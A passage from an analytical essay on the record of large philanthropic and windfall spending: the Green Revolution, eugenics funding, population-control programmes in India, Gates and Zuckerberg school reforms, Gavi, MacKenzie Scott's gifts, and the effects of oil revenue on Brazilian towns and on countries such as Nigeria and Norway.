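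The yield estimate is the more convincing of the two, but it includes the benefit of any extra water and fertiliser that farmers gave to the new varieties in particular, so it doesn't measure the effect of the seeds alone. The income estimate is also harder to attribute to the new crops because many of the countries that relied on rice and wheat were in Asia, and much of Asia later grew quickly for other reasons as well. Douglas Gollin also sat on a panel that assessed the research centres' impact while he was drafting early versions of the paper. But the estimated benefit is so large that it would still be substantial after a big correction. Even if the foundations brought the new crops forward by only one year, and that was worth just a hundredth of the cost of a ten-year delay, the gain would be $830 billion.

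More food also seems to have kept infants alive. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) matched the spread of modern crop varieties to records of more than 600,000 births in 37 developing countries. They found that the varieties' overall effect was to cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of about 18%, with larger effects in poor households. But Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon (2014) found that Indian babies conceived in months when more fertiliser had washed into the water were more likely to die. Safer use of fertiliser could reduce this harm.

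### Who lost from the Green Revolution

In 1941, before the programme started, Carl Sauer, an American geographer who knew Mexico well, warned the Rockefeller Foundation that American plant breeders might ruin Mexico's native crops by replacing them with a few commercial types. He was right to worry about losing variety. The international centres later built large collections of traditional seeds, which preserve the genes but don't keep the old crops growing in farmers' fields.

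Groundwater depletion is a more serious problem. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers have pumped out groundwater much faster than rain replaces it. The new rice made this profitable, and government policy made it worse. State governments supplied cheap or free electricity for pumps, and the central government bought the rice at a guaranteed price. Subsidies also did harm in Indonesia. Farmers sprayed subsidised insecticide, which killed the spiders and other predators that ate a rice pest called the brown planthopper, and the pest multiplied. Scientists at the rice institute helped to work out why, and in 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields, roughly a decade after the first serious outbreaks.

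Defenders of the new crops point out that growing the same food with old seeds would have used more land. Gollin and colleagues find that the Green Revolution reduced the area under crops. James Stevenson and colleagues (2013) estimate that it had saved 18 to 27 million hectares by 2004, an area roughly the size of the United Kingdom. This benefits forests but does not ease Punjab's water problems.

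Critics also said the gains went to richer farmers. In Mexico, the wheat programme mainly helped large irrigated farms in the north-west, while most poor farmers grew maize on dry land. The political scientist Francine Frankel reported in 1971 that larger farmers in India were gaining most, because they could afford wells and fertiliser. Later evidence from irrigated areas was more encouraging. Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy (1991) found that in villages they studied in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, small farmers had caught up in planting the new rice and landless workers had shared in the gains. Poor people in cities also benefited, because they spent much of their income on food, which became cheaper.

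Farmers who couldn't use the new seeds did worst. Their harvests stayed the same, while cheaper grain from elsewhere pushed down the price they got. Many lived in Africa, where people relied on cassava, sorghum and millet. Breeders in rich countries had studied those crops much less than wheat, so improved varieties came later and raised yields less. The foundations chose to start with the crops that were easiest to improve. That was probably the fastest way to feed the most people, but it left some of the poorest waiting decades for better seeds.

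### The Eugenics Record Office

Eugenics was an attempt to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body Carnegie founded in 1902, supported the zoologist Charles Davenport from its first year. In 1910 Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money from Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow. Rockefeller later gave some money too. The office's fieldworkers collected family histories and tried to show that poverty, crime and "feeble-mindedness" were inherited. The Carnegie Institution took over the office in January 1918 and ran it until December 31, 1939, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*.

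The Carnegie Institution mainly gave the Eugenics Record Office a respectable name. The office cost little more than $1 million over its 29 years, and income from an endowment from Harriman covered most of the institution's share, the DNA Learning Center notes. The General Education Board's spending on medical schools was over 90 times the office's total cost.

Harry Laughlin, who ran the office, used that name in Washington, where he became an adviser to the House immigration committee. He presented prejudice as a research finding, telling the committee that people from southern and eastern Europe were of inferior stock. The National Park Service describes his work as the foundation of the Johnson-Reed Act of 1924, which set strict immigration quotas by national origin. That may overstate his influence, because Congress had already passed temporary quotas in 1921 and many voters wanted them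 for their own reasons.

Laughlin also wrote a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people he called socially inadequate. Virginia based its 1924 law on it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in Buck v. Bell in 1927. Laughlin had given written evidence that Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case, was hereditarily unfit, although he had never met her. American states, which alone could order the operations, sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. Indiana had passed the first such law in 1907, three years before the office opened, so sterilisation did not depend on Carnegie's or Harriman's money.

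Other scientists saw the errors early. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London, itself a centre of eugenics, attacked the office's data and careless use of statistics in print. The anthropologist Franz Boas criticised the whole movement in 1916. In 1924 the biologist Herbert Jennings told Congress that Laughlin's figures did not justify favouring northern Europeans. Yet Carnegie Science's *Statement on Eugenics Research* says that only in 1935 did the institution convene a panel, which found that the work lacked scientific merit. The institution closed the office four years later, after a new president, Vannevar Bush, had pushed Laughlin into retirement.

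The institution took 22 years to accept a criticism that a specialist had made in 1913. With no voters or customers to worry about, it had no particular reason to listen. Governments were even slower. The law Laughlin had helped to shape set immigration quotas until 1965, and several states were still sterilising people in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Rockefeller grants in Germany

The Rockefeller Foundation supported German science heavily after the First World War, and some of the money went to eugenics. One recipient was the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics, which opened in Berlin in 1927 under Eugen Fischer. Rockefeller money helped it survive the Depression, and a small grant for research on twins ran from 1932 to 1935. The foundation also funded a psychiatric institute in Munich where Ernst Rüdin studied the inheritance of mental illness. Rüdin later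 helped write the official commentary on the Nazi sterilisation law of July 1933.

Fischer adapted quickly to the new government. Harnack House's *Eugen Fischer* records that he brought his institute into line with Nazi aims and sat as a judge on a court that ordered sterilisations. The institute profited considerably from Nazi race policy, according to *In the Realm of Opportunity*. Its next director, Otmar von Verschuer, received blood and body parts from Auschwitz during the war through his former assistant Josef Mengele. The Rockefeller grant for research on twins had ended years earlier.

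The foundation had no rule for dealing with dictatorships. The historian Kristie Macrakis describes how it struggled with its 1930 promise to spend $655,000 on two other Berlin institutes, for physics and cell physiology. In 1934 it stated that it took no account of flags and frontiers, and it eventually paid for the physics building too. Neutrality made sense when scientists chose their own research, but German scientists could no longer do that. The government was dismissing Jewish researchers and rewarding scientists who served its racial programme. The foundation did help many of the dismissed scholars find posts abroad.

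Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under the 1933 law. Only the state could have done that, and it would surely have done so without foreign grants, since Germany had its own strong eugenics movement. Fischer had co-written a standard textbook on human heredity several years before his institute existed. The grants gave equipment and standing to people who then helped the state choose its victims.

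### The Population Council

After the war, American donors shifted their attention from the supposed quality of populations to their size. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, had travelled widely in Asia and believed that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor. The trustees of the Rockefeller Foundation were wary of the subject because it was controversial, so in 1952 he founded the Population Council with his own money. Its first day-to-day head was Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American Eugenics Society. The council trained demographers, paid for surveys of how many children people wanted, and helped develop cheap plastic intrauterine devices (IUDs), which a doctor inserts into the womb to prevent pregnancy.

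India's government wanted smaller families for its own reasons, and adopted a national family planning programme in 1952, before any foundation was paying for one there. The Ford Foundation began making grants for the work in 1959 and placed advisers alongside officials in the health ministry. Some of its ideas were useful. For example, it helped plan a scheme, launched in 1968, to sell subsidised condoms through tea companies and other firms whose products already reached small village shops.

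A large field trial had already cast doubt on the donors' basic assumption. In the 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for a Harvard study in the Khanna area of Punjab, in which fieldworkers offered contraceptives to some villagers and not to others. Birth rates fell by about as much in both groups. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani later visited the area to find out why, and reported in *The Myth of Population Control* (1972) that many villagers had accepted the tablets out of politeness and not used them. They wanted several sons to work the land and support them in old age.

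The Indian government and its foreign advisers mostly responded by trying harder to persuade people. In 1965 India made the IUD the centre of its programme, set targets for insertions and paid doctors, recruiters and patients for each one. Many women suffered heavy bleeding, and clinics often had nobody to treat them. Insertions fell by about half within two years of their peak. Officials then put more effort into sterilisation, again with targets and payments. In 1971 doctors in one Kerala district performed more than 60,000 vasectomies in a month at a festival-like camp that offered men cash and gifts.

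By then the US government gave far more money to family planning abroad than any foundation did. President Lyndon Johnson had also put more pressure on India than a foundation could by withholding grants. During the droughts of the mid-1960s, he delayed food aid while pressing the Indian government to reform farming and slow population growth.

### Sterilisation during India's Emergency

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no elected office, made sterilisation one of his causes. States gave teachers, policemen and other officials sterilisation targets, and some withheld salaries from those who missed them. In Delhi, people whose homes the government had demolished could often get a new plot only by being sterilised or paying someone else to be sterilised. One night in November 1976,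 police rounded up hundreds of men in the village of Uttawar, south of Delhi, and officials sterilised many of them.

The Shah Commission, an official inquiry, later counted 2.6 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million the following year, nearly twice the government's target. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

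Neither Ford nor the Population Council ordered any of this or had the power to. Both said that family planning should be voluntary. In 1969 the council's president, Bernard Berelson, reviewed more drastic proposals, including compulsory sterilisation, and found most of them impractical or ethically unacceptable. Rockefeller had changed his mind before the Emergency began. At a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974, he called for a thorough rethink that would put more weight on economic development and the position of women. India's health minister, Karan Singh, told the same conference that development was the best contraceptive, but two years later he issued a policy that allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory.

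The foundations still bear some responsibility. For two decades they had treated population growth as an emergency and had helped to build a programme that judged officials by the number of procedures they delivered. Sanjay Gandhi added force to a system that already existed. The historian Matthew Connelly, who worked through the donors' archives for *Fatal Misconception* (2008), thinks their central error was to believe they knew other people's interests better than those people did. Saunders-Hastings objects to the same paternalism in philanthropy generally. The criticism needs some qualification here, because millions of women wanted contraceptives and could not otherwise get them.

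Villagers noticed the abuse at once, but censorship kept most of it out of the newspapers. Foreign funders could have objected but mostly didn't. The World Bank was lending money to the programme, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's determination when he visited India in November 1976. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. Voters removed her party from power, and its losses were heaviest in the northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been harshest. In the next year, sterilisations fell below one million.

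## Evaluations of recent donors' programmes

John D. Rockefeller 3rd took more than twenty years to rethink his approach to population growth. Donors today can find out much sooner whether a programme is working, because researchers often study it while it is still running. Much of the best evidence comes from American schools, where children take standardised tests every year and districts keep records on every pupil.

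### Small high schools

Between 2000 and 2008 the Gates Foundation spent about $2 billion trying to improve American high schools, according to eSchool News' *Gates Foundation* (2009). Much of the money went on replacing large schools with small ones, where teachers could know every pupil and notice when one was falling behind. The grants were temporary, and Bill Gates explained in a passage that Atlantic Philanthropies reproduced that he had hoped the schools would eventually cost the same per pupil as before but work much better.

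In *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates*, Gates (2009) promised to be candid about where his foundation was and wasn't making progress. He wrote that the high school programme "fell short" of its goal of getting more pupils to graduate ready for college, as Sawchuk (2009) reported in *Bill Gates Praises Charter Models*. Many of the schools hadn't raised achievement much, and he thought these were mostly the ones that had avoided radical changes, such as letting the principal choose the teachers. The foundation had already stopped funding small schools in 2008.

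Better evidence came from New York two years later. The city had opened 123 small high schools that didn't select pupils by ability, with $150 million from the foundation. At 105 of them, so many pupils applied that the admissions system chose among them at random. The research firm MDRC could therefore compare pupils who won a place with similar pupils who lost, without the parallel-trends assumption that a difference-in-differences study needs. Bloom and Unterman note in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that the pupils who lost went to more than 200 other high schools, so the comparison was with the usual range of schools in the city.

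The foundation paid for the first full report, *Transforming the High School Experience* (Bloom, Thompson and Unterman, 2010), published in June 2010. Nearly 69% of pupils at the small schools graduated, against roughly 62% of the comparison group, according to Chalkbeat (2010). With more years of data, MDRC found rates of 70.4% and 60.9%. Economists at Duke and MIT also used the lotteries and found benefits. *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent*, published by Education Next, criticised the foundation for ignoring the good news.

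The foundation said it left because too few pupils were ready for college, and the later evidence on that point is less clear. Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019) reports on a follow-up of roughly 10,000 pupils, which found that the small schools helped them stay in college but had no clear effect on whether they finished. Some may have needed more than four years to finish.

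New York received only about 7% of the foundation's high school money, so its results can't show that the whole programme worked. The city was also closing large, failing schools at the time, which other places may not have done. But the foundation seems to have given up on small schools because their average results were poor, even though New York's were succeeding. Pupils there lost little when the foundation left, because the city was paying to run the schools and kept them going.

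### Rating teachers

Next, from 2009, the foundation paid three school districts (Memphis, Pittsburgh and Hillsborough County in Florida) and four charter school networks to rate every teacher using classroom observations and pupils' progress. The districts and networks then used the ratings in decisions about hiring, training, tenure, dismissal and pay. The foundation expected schools to keep more of their best teachers, the other teachers to improve, and poor and minority pupils to benefit most.

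In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues followed the programme for six years for the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research. All seven sites built and used the rating systems. But by 2014–15, with minor exceptions, their pupils' test scores and dropout rates were not dramatically better than at similar sites outside the programme, and poor and minority pupils had no better access to good teachers.

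Stecher and colleagues list several possible reasons, including patchy implementation, too little time, a flawed theory and changes in state policy. Many states adopted similar teacher ratings in those years, partly to win federal grants, so some of the comparison schools were trying much the same thing. The study therefore gives a good estimate of what the foundation's version added, but weaker evidence on whether rating teachers can work.

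The programme cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million, or 37%, according to Education Week (2018). The districts had to put up matching funds. Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* adds the time that staff spent on the ratings, which RAND valued at about $73 million in a single year. If staff time cost that much in all seven years, the total was nearly $1.1 billion. The foundation paid only a fifth of that to try its own idea, and the schools and their other funders covered the rest.

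### Newark

The state of New Jersey had run Newark's schools since 1995. The governor, Chris Christie, chose the superintendent, and the city's elected school board could only advise. In July 2010 Newark's mayor, Cory Booker, met Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, at a gathering of media executives in Idaho. *$100 Million, Mark Zuckerberg, and a Controversial Education Experiment* (Russakoff, 2015) describes how they planned Zuckerberg's gift to the schools in secret over the following weeks. Booker's diary listed their phone calls under "Mr. Z.", and nobody in the schools or in local politics knew about them.

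Booker sent Zuckerberg a proposal that McKinsey consultants had helped write. It listed four criteria for success, and the only one in bold was a blueprint that other American cities could copy. Zuckerberg, who had never visited a Newark school, mainly wanted a labour contract that paid the best teachers much more. Booker asked for $100 million over five years. He later admitted he hadn't known what the plans would cost and had picked a number large enough to attract attention. Zuckerberg agreed on condition that other donors match the sum.

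Booker and Christie chose private money partly because it let them avoid a public process, according to WNYC's *How Booker, Christie Spent the $100 Million Facebook Donation* (2015). Zuckerberg helped two elected politicians get around the people who would have to live with the plan, whereas critics of big philanthropy usually warn about donors overruling elected governments. By January 2015 about $89 million of the $200 million had gone to contracts for teachers and principals, $58 million to charter schools and $21 million to consultants, some of whom earned $1,000 a day. The teachers' contract included $31 million to settle old pay claims, which rewarded good and bad teachers alike.

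Residents objected most strongly to One Newark, a December 2013 plan to merge or relocate schools, let charter schools into district buildings and have families apply for places across the city. *Plan to Revamp Newark District Hits a Nerve* (Sawchuk, 2014) reported that parents asked how children would travel safely and how the district would decide who had to move. The teachers' union fought the superintendent's attempt to lay off teachers by performance instead of seniority. Black children made up about half of the district's pupils but nearly 90% of those affected by the changes, according to a local report quoted in *Feds, Newark, N.J., Schools Reach Agreement Over Civil Rights Complaints* (Mitchell, 2015). Parents filed a federal civil rights complaint, and in 2015 the district agreed to check whether pupils who had moved were falling behind and to help those who were.

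The district replied that it had held more than 100 meetings and that over 10,000 families had applied for places under the new system. The applications suggest that many parents wanted something other than the nearest district school, but they don't prove that families liked the plan, since anyone who wanted a choice of school had to use it.

### What Newark's pupils learned

*School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues, 2019) compared the yearly progress of pupils in Newark with that of similar pupils elsewhere in New Jersey. The table shows, in standard deviations of test scores, how Newark's advantage changed between the two years before the reforms and 2016. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

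| Source of the change in yearly progress | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching within schools | +0.026 | −0.080 |
| Pupils shifting to more effective schools | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| Total | +0.070 | −0.036 |

The gain in English is about what a pupil gets from having an experienced teacher instead of a new one. The overall fall in mathematics is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from closing weak schools and from the growth of charter schools, whose share of pupils rose from 14% to 28%. Those charter schools were unusually good before Zuckerberg's gift, so a city without such schools could copy the whole plan and gain much less.

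The figures for 2016 also look better than those for the whole period. Progress fell in both subjects for the first three years, while schools were closing and many teachers were new. The changes over all five years add up to about −0.01 in English and −0.16 in mathematics. This sum is rough, because gains and losses at school tend to fade, but it suggests that children who attended Newark's schools throughout the reforms gained nothing in English and may have lost ground in mathematics. Later pupils would benefit if the better results lasted.

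Weber and Baker (2017), in *NEPC Review*, doubt even the gain in English, because it appeared suddenly in 2015, when New Jersey introduced a new test, and similar districts nearby improved too. Newark had also started using teaching materials that matched the new test before many other districts did. Chin and colleagues reply that Newark's gain was still about twice the average for the state's other poor districts. Weber and Baker also argue that the charter schools had more money and taught different pupils. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Zuckerberg's foundation paid for the original study and a group backed by teachers' unions helped to fund the critique.

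Test scores in Newark therefore provide little support for the reforms, but they don't show that the reforms were a disaster. Zuckerberg's gift was only about 2% of the district's budget over five years, or 4% with the matching donations. The state could have closed schools and approved charters without the private money, although the money made both easier.

### Vaccines and the World Health Organization

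The Gates Foundation's admirers usually point to vaccines, and above all to Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy them. The foundation launched Gavi in 2000 with a pledge of $750 million, and Gavi has since helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. Gavi estimates that this prevented over 18 million deaths compared with no vaccination, but many countries would have bought at least some of the vaccines without it.

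Governments provide most of Gavi's money. In 2020 donors pledged $8.8 billion for its next five years, of which the foundation pledged $1.6 billion, or 18%. Poor countries also pay part of the cost of the vaccines and employ most of the nurses who give them. Crediting the foundation with 18% of the lives saved would divide the credit by funding without estimating the foundation's effect. Its effect was larger than that if other donors joined because it went first, and smaller if they would have set up something similar anyway.

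Sarah Dykstra, Amanda Glassman and colleagues (2019) estimated Gavi's effect by comparing countries just poor enough to qualify for its help with countries just too rich. For cheap, older vaccines, they found that Gavi's money displaced other spending and didn't raise vaccination rates. For some newer and more expensive vaccines, such as the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, the estimated gains were large but uncertain. This method measures the effect only near the income limit, so Gavi may have done much more in the poorest countries.

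The foundation may have contributed more through ideas than through its share of the funding. It supported research on a scheme in which donors promise in advance to pay for a vaccine that suits poor countries, so that companies have a reason to make enough of it. The scheme still needed government money. In 2009 governments committed $1.45 billion to one for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, and the foundation added $50 million. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) found that this vaccine spread through Gavi's countries almost five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such scheme. This result is consistent with the discovery argument, though it compares only two vaccines.

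A donor this large can also affect what public bodies work on. The foundation provides roughly a tenth of the World Health Organization's (WHO) income. Only member states can vote there, but their compulsory dues cover less than a fifth of the budget, and donors choose the purpose of most of the rest. More than half of the foundation's money for WHO has gone to polio, which now paralyses very few children. Heart disease and diabetes kill millions of people a year but receive much less of this money.

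WHO's member states made ending polio a goal in 1988, before the Gates Foundation existed, and governments attach conditions to their money too. The foundation's influence still worried some insiders. In 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the foundation funded so many leading malaria scientists that they had become reluctant to criticise one another's work. Governments could reduce WHO's dependence on the foundation by paying higher dues, and in 2022 they agreed to raise them in stages. Governments can't count on a donor to make up for funding they withdraw. When the US government said in 2025 that it would stop funding Gavi, the foundation pledged $1.6 billion, the same as before.

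### Gifts without conditions

MacKenzie Scott, who received a large block of Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, tries to avoid telling recipients what to do. By early 2025 she had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. Her staff usually research a charity without telling it, then offer it a large sum to spend on anything, at any speed, with little or no reporting. Giving charities this freedom meets much of Saunders-Hastings's objection to paternalism, although outsiders have no say in which ones Scott picks.

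The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which advises donors, studied MacKenzie Scott's gifts for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 1,900 recipients, of whom 813 responded. The typical gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year, while the typical grant from larger foundations in CEP's records was $123,000.

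Only 2% of recipients reported a major problem with Scott's gift. Half said fundraising had become easier, while 7% said a funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott. Tax filings show that recipients' spending grew by nearly 50% in two years, compared with about 25% at charities of similar size in the same fields, and that they held twice as many months' expenses in reserve. Critics had instead expected small charities to struggle with so much money, other donors to withdraw, and recipients to face a sudden gap once they had spent it.

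The filings show that the money made charities larger and more financially secure, as one would expect from gifts of $5 million. They don't show what happened to the people the charities serve. About 70% of the charities surveyed said they had collected information on their results, but most often this meant counting clients. Scott also looks for recipients with stable finances and experienced leaders, so they might have grown faster than the comparison group even without her money.

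The survey probably makes the gifts look somewhat better than they were. More than half the recipients didn't reply, and Smith Arrillaga and colleagues couldn't check whether those with problems were less likely to answer. Charities hoping for another gift also have little reason to complain. CEP received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. It is also too early to rule out the sudden gap in funding, because only 15% of recipients had spent all of their gift and about a quarter expected at least some difficulty covering the costs afterwards.

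### How donors learned what went wrong

In all three school programmes, the donor changed course before the main evaluation came out.

| Programme | When the donor changed course | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Small high schools | 2008 | 2010, with clear gains in New York |
| Teacher ratings | 2017 | 2018, with no clear gains |
| Newark | 2014 to 2016 | 2017, with mixed results |

Gates relied mainly on the schools' results. Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* reports that he told a meeting of big-city school leaders in 2017 that the foundation would change direction. The foundation, which already had disappointing interim findings from RAND to go on, moved towards improving what schools teach. By contrast, it had abandoned its small-schools programme before anyone had studied the lotteries, even though the programme was working.

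Zuckerberg seems to have learned more from the conflict in Newark about dealing with people than about waiting for evidence. In GW Today's *Why Did $100 Million New Jersey School Reform Fail?*, Russakoff said that Zuckerberg had believed he was doing what local people wanted, but nobody had asked them. He told Herold (2016), in *Zuckerberg Talks Personalized Learning, Philanthropy, and Lessons From Newark*, that he now wanted to listen to communities and work with teachers' unions instead of against them. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged $120 million to schools near San Francisco in 2014. They then backed personalised learning, in which software helps each pupil work at their own pace, although he admitted that no large independent study had shown that it worked.

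Scott would find it harder to learn of a failure because her recipients have to report very little. Her approach relies on thousands of charities noticing their own mistakes. That may work well for a food bank, which can see whether people come back, but less well for a mentoring scheme whose effects take ten years to appear.

Governments also spend heavily on school reforms that fail. The federal School Improvement Grants programme spent about $7 billion on turning around weak schools, and in 2017 the government's own evaluation found no significant effect on test scores, graduation or college enrolment. Congress had already voted to end the programme in 2015. Like the foundation, it acted before the final results were in, and both lost a good deal of money on ideas that had seemed sensible.

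Published evaluations cover a selected sample of donors' programmes. The Gates Foundation paid for the RAND study and the early work on New York, and Zuckerberg's foundation paid for the Newark study. These donors deserve some credit for allowing researchers to publish unflattering results, but a donor who would rather not know can decline to commission a study. Programmes can also close before anyone can evaluate them. The Gates Foundation was the main backer of inBloom, a $100 million project to store pupils' data, which closed in 2014 after parents objected on privacy grounds. Researchers never got to test whether it helped pupils learn, so an average of published results would leave it out.

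## What governments did with windfalls

Economists have used two Brazilian policies to find out what local governments do with a windfall. In 2003, the federal government began drawing towns by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. It thereby gave up much of the control that donors mostly keep over which of their programmes researchers may study. Brazil also shares its oil royalties among coastal towns largely by geography, so some towns grew rich for reasons unrelated to how well they were governed.

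### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, pays royalties of close to 10% of the value of its output, and municipal governments receive about 30% of those royalties. In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 coastal areas that had none, adjusting for location. The rigs were far out at sea and staffed by specialists from elsewhere, so the oil did little for local businesses and could benefit residents mainly through the municipal budget. In 1970, before nearly all the offshore finds, the two groups of areas had similar schooling, literacy and housing after the same adjustment.

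The table compares what towns reported spending from each extra real (100 centavos) of oil revenue with what residents received, according to the census and official records.

| Purpose | Reported spending per extra real | What residents received |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More rubbish collection, no clear gain in water or sewerage, more people in slums |
| Education | 14 centavos | Three more teachers and two more classrooms per million reais, five years later |
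| Transport | 13 centavos | No more paved roads, and possibly fewer |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No clear change |

Even the gain in teachers and classrooms disappears when the comparison uses changes over time instead of levels. If the mayors had shared out the money equally, income per person would have risen by one real for every real of revenue. Instead, average income did not clearly rise, and income in the poorest fifth of households rose by about ten centavos for every real.

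Caselli and Michaels think mayors and their associates took much of the missing money or used it to buy votes. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2008 prosecutors accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the town with the most oil, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Municipal workers' wages had not risen in the oil towns, so higher pay probably doesn't explain the missing money. Slow progress on public works also seems an unlikely explanation, because the towns had been receiving oil money for some time and teachers can be hired quickly. The estimates depend heavily on the two areas with the most oil per person. Without them the results are similar but far less precise.

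Residents had trouble holding anyone to account because few of them knew how much money there was. When a local bulletin in Campos asked people in 2004 to estimate the town's monthly oil income, 66% guessed too low and 15% too high. Royalties gave the small town of Presidente Kennedy the highest output per person in Brazil, but only 38% of its residents had clean water, according to Baragwanath. In *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that royalties paid for many more municipal employees but had no significant effect on education or the supply of health care. Incumbent mayors still gained a large advantage in the next election.

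### More money and weaker candidates

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) studied ordinary federal transfers, a less unusual kind of income than royalties. These transfers rise in steps as a town's population passes fixed thresholds, the first at 10,189 people. A town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than one just below it, but the two should otherwise be much alike. The study used the lottery audits to measure corruption and compared towns on either side of the thresholds, a method called regression discontinuity design.

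| Effect of 10% more money | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Towns where auditors found any corruption | +4.7 |
| Towns where auditors found severe corruption | +7.3 |
| Opposing candidates with a college degree | −2.7 |
| Mayor's chance of re-election | +4 |

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. With a budget of 100, a mayor who steals 10 delivers 10% less than an equally able honest one. With a budget of 200, stealing 10 reduces services by only 5%, which voters may attribute to incompetence. Mayors therefore steal more as budgets grow. The opportunity to steal appeals most to candidates with poor prospects outside politics, so the mayor's challengers get worse and voters have less reason to remove the mayor.

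Federal transfers can do some good even if they tempt mayors. Brollo and colleagues cite Stephan Litschig's finding that transfers under the same rules in the 1980s raised school spending and improved literacy. Local taxes provided only 6% of revenue in towns with fewer than 50,000 people, so voters may have watched the budget less closely than if they had paid for more of it themselves. A national government that taxed AI fortunes would have better auditors and a more attentive press than a small Brazilian town, but it too would be spending money that most voters had not paid.

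Even the promise of a windfall can do harm. Katovich, in *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, followed 48 Brazilian municipalities after companies announced offshore discoveries between 2000 and 2017. By 2017, only 18 had received at least half the revenue they could have expected. Ten years after a discovery, revenue per person in those 18 had risen by 88% compared with places where drilling had found nothing. Spending on education was up 37% and on health 42%, yet public services had got worse. Where the money never came, revenue fell by 45% and investment by 76%. Discoveries had drawn less-educated candidates into politics, and when the money fell short, voters voted out more incumbents. Katovich suggests that this turnover made it harder for towns to adjust.

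### Why oil harms some countries more than others

Resource revenue sometimes leaves a place with worse government or slower growth, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Part of it can happen even if every official is honest. Oil exports push up the value of the currency, which makes the country's other exports more expensive abroad. Factories close, and the country no longer has them when the oil runs out. This is called Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. The Brazilian studies are about the political part of the curse, in which windfall revenue makes capturing the government more profitable than running a business.

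Nigeria is the standard example. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian (2003) calculated that it earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, at 1995 prices. Income per person was roughly the same in 2000 as in 1970, and the share of people living on less than a dollar a day had risen from about 36% to nearly 70%.

Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) tried to explain why other countries escaped. They scored 87 countries' institutions from 0 to 1, using measures such as the rule of law, corruption and the quality of the civil service, and estimated how resources affected yearly growth:

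effect on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The formula gives the effect for a country whose resource exports equal its whole national income, so the effect is a tenth as large when they equal 10%. At a score of 0.5, the formula gives −6.64, which means a country with exports at that 10% level would grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than one with no resources. The effect reaches zero at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries achieved.

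The scores date from the 1980s, when some of these countries had been pumping oil for decades, so oil may have weakened the institutions that later seemed to explain the economic damage. Another problem, raised by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008), is that a badly run country with few factories will depend on its mines whatever they produce, which makes it look as if the mines caused its poverty. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte measured the value of resources in the ground instead of their share of the economy, they no longer found a resource curse.

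Histories of single countries give some support to the view that institutions matter. When companies found oil off Norway in 1969, parliament had controlled the government for over eighty years, and the country had a capable civil service and a large shipping industry. It also had experience taking a public share of a natural resource, because laws from the early twentieth century made private companies hand many of their hydroelectric plants to the state when their concessions expired. Botswana was very poor when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence, but it became one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2003) attribute this partly to Tswana traditions that made chiefs answer to public assemblies. Nigeria was under military rule when its first big oil revenues arrived, around the end of a civil war.

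By this reasoning, the United States would probably handle a new windfall more like Norway than like Nigeria. But its state governments have had mixed results with large windfalls.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway was slow to start saving. It borrowed heavily abroad in the 1970s against expected oil income, created its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. All of its net oil revenue now goes into the fund, which invests only abroad, partly to protect Norwegian exporters from Dutch disease.

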